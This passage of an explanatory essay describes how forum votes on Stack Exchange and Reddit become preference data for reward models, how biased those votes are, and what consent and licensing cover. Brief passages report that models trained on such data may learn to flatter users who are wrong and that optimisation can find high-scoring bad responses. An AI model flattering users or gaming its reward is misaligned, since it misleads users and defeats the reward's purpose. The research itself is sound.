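# Consent and governance when online communities' judgments become a model's values

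## How do votes on a forum become a model's preferences?

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer websites, each devoted to one subject. The largest, Stack Overflow, is for programmers, and more than 170 others cover subjects such as mathematics, physics, typesetting and freelancing. Reddit is a looser public forum, divided into topic communities called subreddits. On both, members vote replies up or down. On Stack Exchange, the person who asked the question can also accept one answer, which shows later readers that it solved the problem. Votes largely determine which replies readers see first, and on Stack Exchange an up-vote also adds to the writer's reputation on that site.

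AI developers also use these votes to train models. If the members of a forum voted one answer above another, a developer can treat that as a record that the first answer is better, and train a model on millions of such records, which are called preference data. The voters were ranking posts for one another, and the developers did not ask them about the new use. Whether developers should have asked, and whether contributors (anyone who posts, votes, edits or moderates) should have a say in the resulting models, depends on what developers take from a vote. Mostly they take only which answer came out ahead.

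### The reward model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. This makes it fluent but doesn't teach it to favor helpful answers over poor ones, since the text contains both. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* as two steps. The developer first trains a separate model on pairwise comparisons, typically made by paid workers, until it can rate any piece of text with a number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses receive higher ratings.

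The separate model is called a reward model or, in some papers, a preference model. It is trained on preference pairs, each containing one prompt and two responses, with one response marked as preferred. Lambert and colleagues point out that reward models had received far less outside scrutiny than the chatbots they shape, even though this is where values enter the system. They put the agreement between reward models and human judgments at roughly 60 to 75%, which gives context for the accuracy figures below.

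Preference pairs are expensive to buy. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Forums hold millions of comparisons that users have already made for free.

### From a thread to a pair

A developer begins with a bulk copy of a site. For Stack Exchange, this copy has usually been the data dump, a file of public content that the company has published periodically. Each thread in it contains a question, its answers and their vote counts.

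Many threads can't be used, because a preference pair needs two answers with different scores. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, found that most Stack Exchange posts have a single reply and that many replies have no up-votes. The researchers discarded these posts and replies.

The developer then needs a rule that turns votes into a score. In 2021 researchers at the AI company Anthropic published one that has since become well known, partly because a lawsuit over Reddit's data cites their paper. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, scored each Stack Exchange answer as

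$$s = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + \text{up-votes})\big) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the asker accepted the answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and gave a score of −1 to any answer whose vote count was negative (which only makes sense if the count is net of down-votes).

Suppose a question has two answers. The asker accepted the first, which has 7 up-votes, so it scores $\log_2(7 + 1) + 1 = 4$. The second has 3 up-votes and was not accepted, so it scores $\log_2(3 + 1) = 2$. The scores differ, so the two answers form a preference pair with the first marked as better.

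The logarithm in the Anthropic rule makes early votes count for much more than late ones. Two unaccepted answers with 7 and 10 up-votes both round to 3, so the rule can't pair them as a better and a worse answer. Acceptance adds as much to the score as doubling the votes. The Qwen rule, from Wang and colleagues, instead subtracts down-votes from up-votes and counts acceptance as one extra up-vote. If neither answer has down-votes, an accepted answer with 6 up-votes beats an unaccepted one with 10 under the Anthropic rule, 4 to 3, but loses under the Qwen rule, 7 to 10. The votes are the same in both cases, and the winner depends on how much weight the developers chose to give the asker's opinion relative to everyone else's.

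For Reddit, which has no accepted answers, Askell and colleagues compared pairs of comment chains that differed only in the last comment, and marked the chain whose last comment had more up-votes as better. They used only subreddits they judged to be high quality, including AskHistorians, changemyview, personalfinance and SkincareAddiction, and removed comments by bots.

### From pairs to a score

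The reward model has to assign a number $r$ to each answer such that preferred answers tend to get higher numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives the probability that answer A beats answer B as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

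The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged.

Training minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the recorded preference:

$$L = -\log P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \log\big(1 + e^{\,r_B - r_A}\big)$$

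If the half-trained reward model gives the accepted answer a reward of 1.2 and its rival 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability that the accepted answer wins is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the rewards were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. In either case, the training algorithm slightly changes the model's parameters to raise the accepted answer's reward relative to its rival's, and the change is larger when the prediction was worse. Over millions of pairs, the model learns which features winning answers tend to have, and it can then score answers that no forum member has seen.

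The forum scores of 4 and 2 determine which answer is A, but they don't appear in these formulas. Training therefore treats wide and narrow wins the same way, unless the developer filters or weights the pairs. To test whether the size of the gap matters, Wang and colleagues grouped Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in votes, from 1–2 up to 11 or more, and trained a separate model on each group. They saw no significant differences, though on RewardBench, one of their five measures, the narrowest group scored 79.9 and the others 84 to 86.

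A finished reward model can steer another model in several ways. The simplest is best-of-N sampling: the language model writes, say, 64 responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the top one. No retraining of the language model takes place. In full RLHF the developer does retrain it, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

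where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term measures how far the new model $\pi$ has drifted from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without some such brake, training tends to find odd responses that score well and are bad.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a newer shortcut, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. *LLUMI* (2026), a project on drafting replies to people who seek mental-health support online, applied DPO to 4,390 pairs from Reddit's mental-health communities. Some pairs consisted of two comments from the same thread, ranked by votes. In others, the researchers paired a top human comment with a response from their own model and marked the model's response as worse.

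### Votes and text are separate uses

Training on votes differs from pre-training on forum text, in which a language model learns to predict the words of posts and needs no votes. In the Anthropic work, training began with 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages and books, and then moved to the votes. Someone who has voted on Stack Exchange for years but never written a post contributes a good deal, but only to the second stage.

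Askell and colleagues found that training on the comparisons alone transferred poorly to other tasks, and they suspected that the model was relying on trivial features such as length. Transfer was much better once they also trained the model to imitate the text of the winning answer, so their vote stage made some use of the writing as well as the votes.

### Correcting for who was seen first

A comment's vote count reflects its visibility as well as its quality. Early comments collect votes for hours before later ones exist, and comments already near the top get more readers. The scoring rules above don't account for when a comment was posted.

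Stanford researchers Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits, including askculinary and legaladvice. They kept a pair only if the comment written later had the higher score. An earlier comment may score higher because it has had more time to collect votes, but a later comment that outscores it probably does so because readers liked it more. They also required every comment to have at least one up-vote beyond its starting score, and excluded comments by moderators and by the person who wrote the post.

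The correction handles one bias but doesn't remove the influence of visible scores on voters. Reddit comment scores are public, and the dataset's documentation cites experimental evidence that a high score attracts more up-votes. If the first few readers of a late comment happen to up-vote it, this effect can help it overtake an older one. The documentation warns that the labels may therefore differ from what the same people would choose if they voted independently, without seeing the score. It also notes that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

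The Stanford team trained a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on SHP and some of Anthropic's data, and it predicted the winning comment 72.8% of the time. The team advises users to favour pairs with a wide gap in score, though the Qwen researchers found that this made little difference. It also warns that a model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one. Stanford NLP's larger successor, *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange data to the Reddit data and has between one and ten million examples.

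### The first large trial: Anthropic in 2021

Askell and colleagues used forum votes to make a small number of paid comparisons more effective, not to replace them. They added the votes as a middle stage of training, which they called preference model pre-training. The model learned first from ordinary text, then from a large number of public comparisons, and finally from a small set of comparisons about the behaviour they cared about.

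The middle stage used 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia, where the researchers looked for edits that reverted suspected vandalism, and they marked the restored version as better. So the work of Wikipedia's patrollers also became preference data, without any votes.

The researchers then tested the models on seven more datasets, covering summaries, common-sense completions and five kinds of ethical judgment. When the final stage of training used 500 labelled pairs, models above about a billion parameters did noticeably better if they had first been trained on the public comparisons, but smaller models did not benefit. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 labelled pairs.

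Surprisingly, Askell and colleagues got better results by splitting up ranked pairs than by training the model to score the preferred answer above the other. When A beat B, they added labels to each answer and trained the model to score "good: A" above "bad: A", and "bad: B" above "good: B", so A and B were no longer compared with each other. On average, this added 5 percentage points of accuracy after 500 labelled pairs and 2 points after 5,000.

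The developers' explanation is that a model that has learned Stack Exchange's exact ranking must unlearn part of it when the next task orders things differently, whereas a rough sense of good and bad carries over more easily. They tested this with an artificial dataset of 676 symbols in an arbitrary order. The more they scrambled the order between the two training stages, the less the first stage helped, and past a certain point it made the results worse. If they are right, the votes were more useful for training after the developers discarded part of what the voters had expressed.

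### Fifteen million pairs: WorldPM

The Anthropic experiment did not show what happens when a developer uses far more votes and larger models. Wang and colleagues studied this in 2025, and their work is the fullest public account of using forum votes as training data.

They first compared sources by training the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the right response higher on three tests of reward models. Random guessing would score 50. RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety. PPE-Human uses the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' responses. RMB's labels come mainly from the language model GPT-4, with checks by people.

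| Votes used in training | RewardBench | PPE-Human | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4 | 62.8 | 76.7 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 83.3 | 62.9 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 55.1 | 59.5 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.2 | 66.1 |

Stack Exchange scores highest throughout. Surprisingly, a model trained only on votes on mathematics answers (second row) judged general conversation about as well as one trained on votes from the whole network. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences transfer across subjects. This is in tension with the Stanford team's warning about unrelated subreddits, although the Stanford models were smaller and of an older type, and were tested on the harder task of predicting a particular community's votes. Every figure in the PPE-Human column is also closer to chance than to full agreement, which is a reason not to make too much of "general preferences".

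The team then gathered every usable pair it could find on Stack Exchange, about 15 million, and trained models of 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, showing each pair once. The benefit of training on more votes depended on the kind of test.

On tests with planted flaws, such as a factual error or a polished answer to the wrong question, the loss fell steadily as the data grew, for all three model sizes. On tests with a correct answer, such as those in mathematics or programming, the smallest model didn't improve on any, the middle one improved on a few, and the largest improved on all. On subjective tests, where the label records what a person or AI judge preferred, more votes brought no improvement at any size, and the loss levelled off early or rose.

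Wang and colleagues suspect a difference in stylistic preferences, and they have some evidence for it. Forum voters somewhat favour longer answers, and an undertrained model exaggerates this preference. Early in training, their model picked the winner 82% of the time when the winner was the longer answer and only 57% of the time when it was the shorter. As training went on, the first figure held steady and the second rose, so the model relied less on length. Chatbot Arena visitors and GPT-4 still favour longer answers, so a model that relies less on length scores lower with them.

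When the researchers controlled for length and formatting, the largest model scored higher than the middle one on most of the subjective tests. More training data still made no difference, and they don't explain why. Votes on technical answers may contain so little information about taste in conversation that a few hundred thousand pairs are enough to extract it.

They also tried cleaning the data by deleting pairs in which an existing reward model disagreed with the vote. This raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 for Quora, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 for Stack Exchange. A model trained on the most strongly rejected Stack Exchange pairs scored 15.8, so it got RewardBench's comparisons wrong about as often as a good model gets them right. From this they argue that the rejected votes are genuine preferences pointing the other way, and that filtering replaces the forum's judgment with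 the filter's. The second claim seems right. The low score is weak evidence for the first, because the filter itself scored 91.9 on RewardBench, and training on pairs chosen for contradicting it would teach a model the opposite of RewardBench whether the voters were sincere or careless.

Training on forum votes before paid data helped here much as it had in 2021. With about 7,000 labelled pairs, prior training on votes raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score on a programming test from 70.5 to 78.8. With 800,000 labelled pairs, it raised the score from 82.3 to 82.4.

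In the last experiment, the team tested the forum-vote model in Alibaba's own RLHF process. They trained two reward models on in-house preference data, one of them starting from the forum-vote model, and used each to train a chatbot. They report gains of 4% to 8% on in-house tests, but only three of the five gains fall in that range. Scores rose by 7.9 points in programming, 5.0 in instruction following, 4.6 in creative writing, 2.3 in mathematics and 1.1 in open question answering.

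The same paper contains a reason to expect less from reward models in future. Forum votes scaled best on mathematics and code, but developers can now check these automatically and have less need of a learned score there. Wang and colleagues consider reward models indispensable where no rule can settle what is better, but they think progress there depends more on better annotation than on more data.

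### What is known about models in use

The clearest public case of forum votes being used in a widely used model is Meta's chat model, Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 2.9 million comparisons gathered for the model's reward models, including 1,038,480 from Stack Exchange and 74,882 from SHP, which together make up 38% of the total. Meta's own paid annotators supplied a little under half. These shares do not describe the final training mix, because Meta used all of its own helpfulness comparisons but only a sample of the public sets. Meta first used the public sets to get started while it collected its own data, and kept them because they did no harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit.

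That reward model learned to predict the votes. It agreed with held-out SHP labels 80.0% of the time and with Meta's own helpfulness annotators 63.2% of the time. Some of the gap must be due to Meta's pairs being harder to judge, because its annotators were often choosing between two very similar responses.

Researchers still use this method. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preference pairs with the same Bradley-Terry formula, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) still treats that formula as the standard objective. Researchers also still use the old votes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) draws on four of the SHP subreddits, including askbaking and askphilosophy.

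The source of preference pairs has changed, however. Driss and colleagues describe preference data as "often based on LLM judges", meaning that a language model makes the comparison. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. Lambert also explains that fresh comparisons are technically preferable because they work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Forum answers don't meet this condition because people wrote them. They suit an early stage of training, and both Anthropic and the Qwen team used them there.

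The public does not know whether today's leading commercial models have such a stage. The Qwen result comes from an internal trial and does not show that a released product used the votes. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and a description of how it was collected. A Stack Exchange member usually cannot find out whether a particular chatbot learned from their votes.

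## Whose values do those votes carry?

A reward model that predicts votes has learned a community's values only if members vote for what they value, voters resemble the other members, and each voter judges independently. A developer who mixes votes from several communities also has to assume that they want roughly the same things. None of these conditions fully holds on Reddit or Stack Exchange.

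### What a vote can mean

An up-vote doesn't record the voter's reason. On an answer to a programming question, it may mean that the code ran or that the answer was quick to read. Elsewhere it may mean that the voter agreed or laughed. People also use votes to enforce rules. The subreddit r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, so a member may down-vote a correct answer that cites nothing. On its company blog, Stack Overflow (2010) called voting the main way in which the community governs the site from day to day.

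Members of the same forum can also mean opposite things by the same vote. The rule on r/unpopularopinion is to upvote opinions that really are unpopular, even if the voter dislikes them. *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), an interview study, found that some users didn't know the rule and upvoted whatever they agreed with, as they would elsewhere on Reddit. Reddit's app and redesigned site did not display the forum's reminder of the rule. A preference pair from this forum could therefore record either agreement or disagreement, and the vote count doesn't show which.

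Some voters haven't read what they vote on. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, logged everything that 309 volunteers did on Reddit for a year. The volunteers voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of them without first opening the post or its comments. This is less of a problem for preference data because developers mostly compare comments, whose text appears on the page where people vote on them.

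### Who votes

The best demographic figures cover Reddit's users as a whole, not just those who vote. Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, report that 26% of US adults use the site, up from 18% in 2021. About four in ten college graduates use it, compared with 15% of people with a high school education or less. Users are also more likely than other Americans to be under 30, male and Democratic. The survey doesn't cover Reddit's many users in other countries.

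Only a small part of this group does much voting. About half of the 309 volunteers, all keen enough to install a research tool, voted in fewer than 1% of their recorded interactions with the site. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) roughly estimates that 0.25% of daily visitors vote, but the study did not test this figure with its own data. On Stack Overflow, new members must first earn the right to vote. The company's early analysis, Stack Overflow (2009), found that most users didn't vote and that people with more reputation voted more. Most votes still came from low-reputation users because there were so many of them.

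Even a random 1% of a large forum's members would represent the rest quite well, but voters choose themselves and can vote as often as they like up to a daily limit. In 2010 Stack Overflow introduced a badge for casting the maximum of 30 votes in one day. Someone who does that every day for a year casts almost 11,000 votes, while another member may cast three. Preference data built from vote totals can't be adjusted to give these two people equal weight.

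The people who vote first are a still smaller group. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) reports that, among surveyed players of an online game, 63% said they voted on Reddit posts, but only 13% said they voted in the listing of new posts, where a post gets its first votes.

### When they vote

The first votes on a comment influence later voters, who can see them. High scores alone can't prove this, since a good comment would attract up-votes both early and late. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, showed it with an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit, which they could not name for legal reasons. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive an early up-vote, an early down-vote or no added vote.

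The next person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it too, and the comment's final score was 25% higher on average. A false down-vote also attracted further down-votes, but other readers corrected it with up-votes, and the two effects cancelled out. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the false votes drew more people into voting but also changed how they voted, so turnout can't account for the whole effect. According to MIT News, false up-votes attracted more up-votes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

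Results on Reddit were different. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) cast random votes on 93,019 new posts and, in a separate trial, on 96,486 comments. An up-vote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average but did not reliably raise the average score of comments. A down-vote lowered posts by 5% and comments by 37%, with no sign of the correction that Muchnik and colleagues had seen. The averages for comments are unstable because a few comments get very high scores. Still, both studies show that a single arbitrary vote can change a total, although their results differ on which kind of vote does so.

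On Stack Exchange, voters also see who wrote an answer. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) estimated how much this matters on the sites for English, mathematics and general computing. They could not run an experiment, so they looked for variables that would change what voters saw without changing the quality of the answer. One was how promptly the answer arrived, which they used to separate the effect of early votes and page position from that of quality. They found that an author's gold badges, which are rare awards, raised the votes on an answer considerably, but the author's reputation score had little effect. Early votes and a high place on the page also increased votes. Their method depends on prompt answers not also being better ones. That is doubtful, so they adjusted for the author's record.

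GuessTheKarma tested how well Reddit scores reflect people's preferences by showing players pairs of images from the site without their scores and asking which they preferred. It collected 20,674 judgments on 400 pairs. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in only 68% of pairs. The figure rose to nearly 90% when one image had a low score and the other was among the highest in its subreddit. The images came from forums such as r/aww and r/funny, and votes on technical answers may be more reliable.

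Some of these distortions harm a reward model more than others. If luck decides which of two comments gets the first up-vote, the error is unrelated to the text, and such errors largely cancel out over millions of pairs. Badges can do more harm because authors with gold badges probably write in recognisable ways, and a model that sees only their text can learn to reward that style for votes that the badge attracted.

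### What pooling does to communities that disagree

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer one score, whoever is judging it. Suppose a large forum prefers a joke to a sourced explanation in 90% of comparisons, and a small forum prefers the explanation in 90%. If the large forum supplies nine-tenths of the data, the joke wins in

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

of all pairs. A reward model that can't tell the forums apart fits these pairs best when the joke's score exceeds the explanation's by

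$$r_{\text{joke}} - r_{\text{explanation}} = \ln\frac{0.82}{0.18} \approx 1.5$$

The model then predicts the large forum's preference quite well and gets the small forum's backwards. If the two forums supplied equal amounts of data, the joke would win half the time and the best difference would be zero, so the model would learn to be indifferent even though both forums have a preference.

Real forums differ in size by at least this much. For *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected 1.37 million preference pairs from 187 subreddits. Gender and sexuality communities supplied 52% of the pairs and history communities 2%.

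Kumar and colleagues tested whether a reward model does better when its input identifies the community that voted. For each of five groups of subreddits, they trained two reward models from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. One received only the question and the answer, while the other also received the subreddit's name. The table shows how often each model picked the comment that the community had preferred.

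| Group of subreddits | Without the name (%) | With the name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 |

The subreddit's name helped in every group, but never by more than 1.2 percentage points. These gains probably understate how much communities differ, because a question often reveals which forum it was written for. Someone who asks about retiring at 40 is probably not writing to a forum for people in debt. Kumar and colleagues found evidence for this when they used the same data to train models that write answers. The name helped more when the subreddit was harder to guess from the question.

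In that second part, GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more up-votes in the subreddit. It chose the answer from the model given the subreddit's name 55% to 62% of the time, depending on the group. When the researchers gave that model the name of a random subreddit from the same group instead, its answers beat those it wrote with the right name in only 41% to 48% of comparisons. The model had therefore learned something about particular communities, beyond the benefit of having a name in the prompt.

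Human judges also preferred the answers written with the name, by 46.5% to 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, and it's plausible that pooled training had served that community worst. For history forums the human results were mixed. The judges were predicting how each community would vote, but 42% of them were new to the subreddit they judged.

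### Can a model recognise what a community values?

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, including r/askscience, r/legaladvice, r/socialism and r/2007scape, a forum for players of an online game. Half of the comments had scores in the top 5% of their subreddit, and the other half came from the bottom 70%. The model had to tell which group each comment came from. Leaving out the comments in between made the task easier and the labels more trustworthy.

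The measure is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Some models received only the comment. In a second test, the language models also received a description of the subreddit and the comment being replied to.

| Model | Comment only | With community and parent comment |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detector (less toxic counts as better) | 0.45 | – |
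| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| DialogRPT, an older model trained on Reddit scores | 0.59 | – |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), trained on the task | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, one model for all subreddits | 0.73 | – |
| ModernBERT, one model per subreddit | 0.74 | – |

A small model trained on the communities' votes did better than a much larger one that was only given instructions. The toxicity detector did worse than chance, so politeness was no guide to the votes. When Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes, they found that it often rejected short, funny or mildly profane comments that members had liked, and that it mistook gaming in-jokes for irrelevant comments. It also accepted comments that sounded authoritative but fell short of r/AskHistorians' standards.

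With simple prompts, the language models missed over 80% of the comments that communities had voted up. Goyal and colleagues suspect that training with human feedback has taught the models to confuse "desirable" with "sanitized". Part of the result has a simpler explanation. The prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% by votes, but half of the test comments were in that group, so a model that took the question literally would say no almost every time. The language models also answered only yes or no, while ModernBERT gave graded scores, which AUROC rewards. Gemma also answered only yes or no and still beat the GPT models, so the advantage of training on votes is real. But the GPT models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the test doesn't show what current ones can do.

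Goyal and colleagues conclude that quality is not universal and that communities need models of their own. Training a separate ModernBERT for each subreddit improved the score by only 0.01 over one model for everyone. This is weak support for their conclusion, although each local model had only about a fifteenth of the data. Much of what a model can learn from votes seems to be common to many forums, since ComPO's gains were also small and the Qwen team found that votes on mathematics helped a model judge general conversation. The local part is smaller, but it includes the jokes and standards of evidence by which members would recognise their own community.

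Even the best model, at 0.74, left much unexplained. Some of that must be due to timing and visibility, which no model can infer from a comment's text. The comments also date from 2016 and 2017, and a community's tastes may have changed since.

### Approval from the person who asked

Most forum voters are reading an answer to someone else's question, so they have less reason than the asker to reward flattery. In most other preference data, the judge is the person in the conversation or someone playing that part. If these judges reward agreement, a model trained on their choices may learn to agree with users who are wrong.

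*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) measured how far the responses in three preference datasets endorsed what users had claimed. HH-RLHF contains the choices of crowd workers whom Anthropic asked to judge responses as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes from its visitors, and Community Alignment contains judgments from annotators in five countries. A language model rated each response on a scale from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation.

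The researchers then found that in HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more validating one in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. A positive margin does not by itself show flattery, because many users are right, and the margins were often largest where the user's claim was valid.

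The cases where the user was wrong are more worrying. When users made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena visitors clearly preferred to have the claims endorsed (a margin of 23.4 points), while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred a challenge (−2.3 points). Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences to who was judging, what examples they saw and what question they answered. None of the three datasets contains forum votes, and whether bystanders are less susceptible remains untested.

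### Delphi and the forum of verdicts

On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members reply with a verdict, usually a standard abbreviation, and their reasons. For *Scruples* (2020), Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi collected 32,000 anecdotes and 625,000 verdicts from the forum. A verdict is much clearer than an up-vote, because the member has answered a stated moral question. The researchers also recorded how the verdicts on each anecdote were split, so a model could learn that people had disagreed about it.

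The following year the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system that gave moral judgments on any situation a visitor typed in. Liwei Jiang and colleagues had trained it on 1.7 million examples from several datasets, including *Scruples*. Visitors soon got it to produce racist judgments, and to approve of terrible acts by adding that the acts would make everyone happy.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that Delphi presented a record of some people's opinions as a ruling on what is right, and that averaging many opinions doesn't produce an ethical theory. Delphi's developers replied that the system was a research prototype meant to describe people's judgments, not to advise anyone, and they added warnings to the website. They also said that Reddit had supplied situations, while the judgments came from crowd workers in the United States. They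 had used comparisons made by crowd workers from *Scruples*, not the forum's verdicts.

The reply addresses the charge that Delphi had absorbed Reddit's morals, but not the objection to how its answers were presented. A visitor who typed a question and read "It's wrong" saw a ruling, but not who had made the underlying judgments or how many had disagreed. Members of r/AmItheAsshole had a separate complaint, that many people took Delphi for a machine version of their forum although its answers rested on other people's judgments of the members' stories.

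### Being copied and being misrepresented

Contributors can object to the use of their votes for two reasons. A developer may have copied their judgments without asking, and they can object to that however accurately the model reproduces them. The model may also misrepresent their judgments, for instance by rewarding confident prose as the preference of historians who had voted for answers that cite sources. A contributor might gladly accept the copying and still resent being misrepresented.

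Withdrawing from the data would answer the first objection but can make the second worse. Suppose half of the small forum's voters in the two-forum example withdrew their votes. The joke would then win 86% of the pooled comparisons instead of 82%, and the model's predictions about the remaining members would be wrong with more confidence than before. Before consenting, voters would therefore need to know that the developer wants to use their votes, which other communities' votes it plans to add, and in what proportions.

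## What did contributors agree to, and who can enforce it?

Nobody gave voters on Stack Exchange or Reddit that information. They accepted each site's terms of service, usually by opening an account, and those terms mostly cover the text people post. Posts, votes and personal data fall under different laws, which give rights to different people, so a developer may have permission to use one but not another.

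### Posts on Stack Exchange

People who write on Stack Exchange keep the copyright in their posts and license them to everyone under CC BY-SA, a standard licence from the nonprofit Creative Commons. Anyone may copy and adapt a post, even for profit, as long as they credit the author and release any adaptation they publish under the same licence, a condition known as share-alike. Authors can't withdraw this permission. Posts since May 2018 carry version 4.0 of the licence, and older ones carry 2.5 or 3.0.

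The attribution and share-alike conditions of CC BY-SA apply only when someone shares the material, or an adaptation of it, with the public. A developer who downloads ten million answers and trains a model on them in private does not yet have to credit their authors. The developer's obligations become less clear once the model or the text it writes is published. If the model contains the answers or counts as an adaptation of them, the developer would have to credit an enormous number of authors and offer the model under CC BY-SA. If it is more like a set of statistics about the answers, neither condition applies.

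Two European courts have reached different conclusions about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it did not store them. A week later, in a case the music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a Munich court held that the company's models did contain copies of song lyrics, which they could reproduce almost word for word. By the Munich court's reasoning, a chatbot would contain copies of the Stack Exchange answers it had memorised, but probably not of the others. A reward model is even harder to treat as a copy, because it outputs only a number.

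The developer may not need the licence. Creative Commons says its conditions bind only people who need the copyright holder's permission. If an exception to copyright covers the training, such as fair use in the United States or text and data mining in the EU, the developer can disregard the licence. If no exception applies, Creative Commons expects developers to give credit, and to apply share-alike to any dataset, model or output they share that counts as an adaptation. This reading of the licence is correct, but it means that an author who chose CC BY-SA to get credit can't count on getting it.

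Under Stack Exchange's terms, contributors also license their content directly to the company, which may exploit it commercially even after they remove it. The company can therefore sell developers access to the content whether or not CC BY-SA covers training.

If a developer breaks the public licence, the author has to enforce it, because US law allows only the copyright owner or an exclusive licensee to sue for infringement, and Stack Exchange's licence is not exclusive. An American author must also register the work with the Copyright Office before suing, and can usually claim fixed statutory damages only if the work was registered before the infringement. Few contributors will have registered their answers.

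### Posts on Reddit

Reddit users keep the copyright in their posts but license them to Reddit, not to the public. The licence is perpetual, irrevocable and royalty-free, and Reddit can pass it on to other companies. Users also waive any claim to attribution. The User Agreement now lists AI training as a permitted use, and someone who joined in 2010 accepted that clause by continuing to use the site. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Top Lawyer Bristles at Reddit, Amazon Litigation* (2025) puts the licensing agreements that Reddit struck in 2024 at $203 million.

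Users can still publish the same text elsewhere, license it to someone else, or delete it. Reddit uses a "compliance API" to notify its licensees when a user deletes a post, so that they can remove it too. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, has cited this as a reason to require developers to sign an agreement. This protects users by getting stored copies deleted, but it doesn't remove what a model has already learned from a post.

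### Votes

A vote is probably not a copyrighted work. Copyright protects original expression, and the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that an alphabetical list of telephone subscribers had too little creativity to qualify. *CDN v. Kapes* (1999) is more favorable to voters. In that case, a US appeals court protected a guide's estimates of coin prices because its editors had used judgment to reach them. Voters also use judgment, but they can express it only by choosing up or down, and the site's software adds up the votes.

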